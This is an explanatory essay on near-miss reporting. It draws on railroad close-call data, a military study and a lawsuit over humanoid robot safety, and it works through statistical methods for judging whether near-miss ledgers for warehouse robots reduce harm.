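In October 2025, CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, published *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near-Miss Reporting* (Nana, Schleeter and colleagues, 2025), which the Department of Defense had commissioned. The researchers compared the data fields that military and civilian near-miss schemes collect. They also talked to 13 civilian experts, from industries including construction, health care and warehousing, and to six experts on the military's systems. Some of those systems are narrow, with one for bird strikes, one for faulty airdrops and one for cranes.

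The study favours shared definitions, priority for the events that could have done the most harm, and feedback to people who report, which gives them a reason to report again. It also discusses sensors that could capture events automatically and language models that could help sort written reports.

This advice is sensible, but it is based on comparisons and expert opinion. Nana and colleagues did not test whether units that follow these practices have fewer accidents.

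### What fear of blame can hide

US railroads have the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which is modelled on aviation's scheme. NASA runs it with the Federal Railroad Administration, the participating railroads and the unions. NASA anonymises the reports, then a team at each railroad, usually made up of workers, managers and government inspectors, looks for causes and proposes changes.

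One of the scheme's successes involved damaged track switches. A train that runs through a wrongly set switch can damage it. At one railroad, according to people whom Ranney and colleagues interviewed, crews sometimes tried to repair the switch themselves without telling a manager. If they got it wrong, the next train derailed. Once the scheme protected crews from discipline, they reported the damage to managers, who had it repaired immediately.

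Something similar might happen in a warehouse. A technician who has taped over an oversensitive scanner to get through a shift will probably admit it only if doing so is unlikely to get them fired.

Formally protecting people who report doesn't guarantee that they will trust the system. At two railroad sites, the share of workers willing to report rose from about half to 83% over several years. At another it fell from 82% to 62%, after disputes over the rules and after some people who had reported were disciplined. Of the unwilling workers there, 55% said reporting was too much bother, 29% feared punishment and 23% expected nothing to change. Shorter forms might persuade some of those who found it too much bother, but the others need to see the site keep its promises.

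### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, alleges that the company had no formal system for reporting incidents or tracking near misses. He sued in federal court in northern California on November 21, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports.

DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of Gruendel's complaint against Figure AI, describes an alleged near miss in which a robot left a deep dent in a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. The complaint also alleges that the company removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without the safety team's approval. Gruendel sent written warnings to senior managers, and says the company dismissed him days after the most detailed ones, citing a "change in direction".

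Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure AI calls the allegations falsehoods, says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and intends to discredit the claims in court. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so the claims remain unproven.

If the refrigerator incident happened as alleged, a ledger entry would record the robot's intended movement, the force of the blow and the distance to the employee. Without one, a court may have to rely largely on what people remember. California law presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a safety complaint, unless the employer can show otherwise, but this protection helps only after someone has lost a job. Confidential reporting might not have helped either, because everyone at a company knows who its head of safety is.

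### Automatic capture or human reports?

With automatic capture, nobody has to decide whether to report a near miss, so fear, forgetting and paperwork don't prevent it from being recorded. But automatic capture misses anything its triggers don't cover. No trigger on a train would have recorded a crew's botched repair, and a robot's data won't show why a technician taped over the scanner.

Human reports can also lack details that follow-up calls fail to recover. Only 50% to 60% of railroad workers respond when NASA phones them for more detail, according to Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*. Some workers don't trust the process, and others may ignore calls from an unknown number.

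A site that uses both methods can estimate how much it is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automatic triggers find 40 near misses in a year, workers report 15, and 10 events appear on both lists. The triggers found 10 of the 15 that workers reported, or two-thirds. If they found the same share of all near misses, the total was

40 × 15 ÷ 10 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 + 15 − 10 = 45 different events, so about 15 of the estimated 60 went unrecorded. The true number unrecorded is probably higher. The calculation assumes that workers are no more likely to report an event that a trigger caught than one it missed, but when a robot brakes hard in front of someone, the braking tends to set off a trigger and the worker tends to report it.

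### Who should see the entries?

United's warning in 1974 reached only United's pilots. Similarly, a robot maker that keeps its ledger private leaves workers at other companies without warning of the same hazards. But publishing everything gives companies a reason to record less. California's disengagement totals were used to rank companies within five days of their release.

Confidential sharing through a neutral operator avoids some of this. Railroads in C3RS also meet every year to discuss common problems. Multer and colleagues found that the railroads talked more about reporting than about which changes had worked, largely because few had tracked the changes. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit for Congress, also found that communication could be better.

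Anonymity is difficult in a small industry. Multer and colleagues list confidentiality at smaller railroads as a weakness of the scheme. One of the four original sites later left, partly because it doubted that a national database would protect its identity and its employees' identities. The problem would be worse for robotaxi companies, since an account of three driverless cars entering a closure on a California freeway would identify Waymo even with the name removed.

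The best arrangement probably combines public and confidential reporting. Companies would publish their injuries, their most serious near misses and their exposure, so that outsiders can judge them. They would share the detailed entries with each other through an operator that can't punish them and doesn't compete with them. Confidentiality should protect the person who reported, but it shouldn't let a company hide a known danger from the people working beside its machines.

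### Does preventing small events prevent serious ones?

Many managers count near misses because of a ratio that dates from 1931. H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. He also argued that these events largely share the same causes, which suggests that a company can prevent rare serious injuries by dealing with the frequent minor ones.

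Heinrich's ratio is weak evidence. Later researchers couldn't check it because they didn't have his records. We also have no reason to expect one ratio to hold everywhere. Within health care alone, the Institute of Medicine estimates that near misses are up to 7 to 100 times as frequent as events that harm patients.

Small and serious events do not always rise and fall together, because their causes can differ. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded non-fatal injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.5 to 2.4 per 100 full-time workers between 2011 and 2023, while the rate of fatal injuries among all workers was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. Employers may have become less thorough about recording minor injuries, which would explain part of the difference. But common injuries such as strained backs rarely kill anyone, while transport accidents account for more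 than a third of deaths.

Some near misses share a cause with a serious accident. A switch that one train damages can derail the next. In the warehouse, a planner that doesn't detect a worker in dark clothing could miss another on a day when the scanner also fails.

A reviewer therefore has to look for the shared cause in each case. Suppose 90 of a site's 100 monthly entries are stops for boxes and 10 are stops for people the planner missed. Keeping boxes out of the aisles would cut the total by 90% without reducing the risk to people. The 10 entries deserve most of the attention because the same failure could injure someone if there were one less barrier.

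### Doubts from health care

The argument for near-miss reporting in hospitals relies heavily on aviation. The Institute of Medicine cites the airline industry's use of near-miss data to design safer systems. Ranney and colleagues also start from the premise that close-call schemes work in other industries. Each field's confidence in near-miss reporting comes partly from other fields, but aviation's ASRS has no comparison group to show how many accidents it prevented.

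Studies in health care often measure intermediate outcomes rather than harm. Crane, Sloane and colleagues set up anonymous near-miss reporting in seven varied primary care practices, and the reports led to changes in policy and procedure. They concluded that such a scheme needs committed leaders, incentives and reminders for staff, and a form that is easy to fill in. The results show that a practice can run a scheme and that staff will use the reports, but not that fewer patients came to harm, since a changed procedure may be no better than the old one.

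Woodier found that healthcare staff disagree about what counts as a near miss. This adds to the doubt, because a hospital could halve its total just by rewriting its guidance.

These reasons to doubt the claims for near-miss schemes don't show that the schemes fail. Serious harm is so rare in any one practice that a small study could easily miss even a large benefit.

### More reports, fewer interventions

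A rising incident count is often a good sign. At one railroad site, incidents in a category consisting mainly of run-through switches rose from an average of 0.3 to 2.8 a month after the first few years of C3RS. Ranney and colleagues attribute this to better tracking. Over the same period, the monthly cost of accidents caused by human error fell by 53% relative to traffic. That fall could be due to chance, and the calculation leaves out one derailment that cost more than $2 million. Even so, it would be wrong to conclude from the higher count that the site had become nine times as dangerous.

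A falling count can be just as misleading. Reports to C3RS dropped by 64% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic cut the number of trains and removed many of the people who knew how the scheme worked.

With robots, the same doubt applies to interventions. Suppose the warehouse's scanner stopped robots for people 60 times a month before a software update and 30 times a month after it. The robots may be safer because the planner now slows them down earlier, so the scanner has to stop them less often. Or a barrier may be failing because dust has built up on the scanner and it detects fewer people.

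Staff can't separate these explanations from the counts alone, but they can test the scanner. Every week, they can put a mannequin in the aisle at a fixed distance, with the planner's detection switched off. A working scanner should stop the robot every time. The site can also check how often the planner slowed for a person before the scanner had to act. If both results are good, the fall in the counts is probably real.

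The number of entries in a new ledger should normally rise over the first few months, as people learn what to report and find that nothing bad happens to them when they do.

### Working out a rate

A count means little without the exposure behind it. Suppose the warehouse robots had 12 near misses in 4,000 robot-hours with their old software and 30 in 20,000 robot-hours with the new version. The count more than doubled, but the rate halved:

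12 ÷ 4,000 = 3.0 per 1,000 hours

30 ÷ 20,000 = 1.5 per 1,000 hours

Chance affects both figures. If near misses happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. Standard tables then give 95% intervals for the true average of about 6.2 to 21.0 events for a count of 12, and 20.2 to 42.8 for a count of 30. Dividing by the hours in each period converts these to intervals for the rates.

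| Software | Events | Robot-hours | Rate per 1,000 hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 12 | 4,000 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 5.2 |
| New | 30 | 20,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.1 |

The intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the rates differ, so it is better to calculate an interval for their ratio. The old rate is 2.0 times the new one, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 4.0, so the new software may have cut near misses by as much as three-quarters or had no effect. An improvement is the most likely explanation, but the site should keep counting.

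The true uncertainty is probably wider than this because near misses come in clusters. If one broken lamp caused five of the 12 events, at most eight of them are independent. Encounters with people would also measure exposure better than hours, as they did for the retrained software.

Now suppose that nobody was hurt in the 20,000 hours. The rate of injury was zero, but the true risk may not be. If the risk is r per hour, the chance of getting through 20,000 hours without an injury is

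e^(−20,000 × r)

This falls to 5% when 20,000 × r is about 3, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is

r = 3 ÷ 20,000 = 0.00015, or 1.5 in 10,000 per hour

That is one injury every 6,700 robot-hours, a total that ten robots working 16 hours a day would reach in six weeks. A site could therefore have no injuries in 20,000 hours and still have a risk that most sites would consider unacceptable. Near misses are useful partly because they provide some evidence of that risk before anyone is injured.

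### Studies that measured later harm

The most thorough evidence comes from railroads. Ranney and colleagues followed four sites for about five years after each joined C3RS and compared accidents before and after joining. They did not name the sites in the results.

| Site | What they counted | Before or low use | After or high use | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments from human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 (down 41%) | Similar site: 2.15 to 2.35, no significant change |
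| 2 | Derailments from damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 (down 30%) | None at another site |
| 3 | Derailments in the yard, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 (down 20%, not significant) | None at another site |
| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 (down 32%) | Areas outside the scheme: 391 to 234 (down 40%) |

Derailments at Site 4 fell by 32%, but they fell by even more where the scheme didn't operate. Ranney and colleagues concluded that C3RS had no effect on derailments at that site. Sites 2 and 3 had no such comparison, and their results might look equally unimpressive with one.

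Site 2's result also depends on how the researchers divided the time. They compared months in which workers reported at least one damaged switch with all other months, including nearly four years before the scheme began. They chose this division because people at the site had told them that reports of damaged switches were preventing derailments. That is a reasonable way to test a mechanism, but it leaves more room for a result that fits the theory than a simple before-and-after comparison does. The researchers estimated that the reduction would have been close to 50% without heavy snow in the later years. Injuries at Site 2 were also 18% lower in a period when the team was making relevant changes.

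Site 1 provides the strongest evidence for the scheme. Derailments fell there but not at the comparison site, and Site 1 made changes that could plausibly prevent them, such as installing a camera in the yard and reflective markers that made switch positions easier to see. But the drop has other possible explanations. Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's rate, and places with unusually bad records often improve anyway. Site 1 also appears to have had another safety program at the time.

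Site 4 had more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site, but it made few changes, and workers didn't help carry them out. Some workers seemed to report mainly to avoid discipline, and their reports had too little detail for anyone to find a cause. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of whether a ledger works.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Multer and colleagues found that railroads in the scheme sometimes, but not consistently, had lower accident rates than others, and they couldn't account for other differences between the railroads. They also classified 232 corrective actions that the railroads chose after learning about hazards. Most were of the weaker types, with 43.5% administrative, such as new procedures and written notices, and 27.2% symbolic, such as signs. Only 15.5% were engineering changes.

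The newest study, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), covers a trial at one of the country's largest railroads. It was meant to document how the railroad introduced the scheme and suggest improvements, not to measure harm, so it doesn't resolve the question.

No published study appears to compare injuries with and without a near-miss ledger for warehouse robots, self-driving vehicles or automated laboratories. The closest evidence comes from experiments such as OopsieRecover, in which a recorded correction kept a robot arm away from a steam handle in ten trials out of ten. That shows a record can prevent a repeat of one known event. A site also has to notice the event, diagnose it correctly and keep the repair in place for years, none of which the experiment tested.

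A single warehouse couldn't run the missing study. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a ledger had halved injuries, the study would need about 47 injuries in the period before the ledger was introduced and 23 in an equal period after. Even at the upper limit of 1.5 injuries per 10,000 hours, a warehouse with ten robots working 16 hours a day would take more than five years to record 47 injuries, and would then need another five years of data with the ledger.

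A company with 40 such warehouses could do it much faster by choosing 20 at random to start ledgers first and counting injuries the same way at all 40. At the same injury rate, it would have enough data in a little over three months, or in less than three years if injuries were ten times rarer. Differences between warehouses would lengthen this somewhat. If the company found a serious hazard, it would also have to fix it at all 40 warehouses, which would make the ledgers look less effective than they were.
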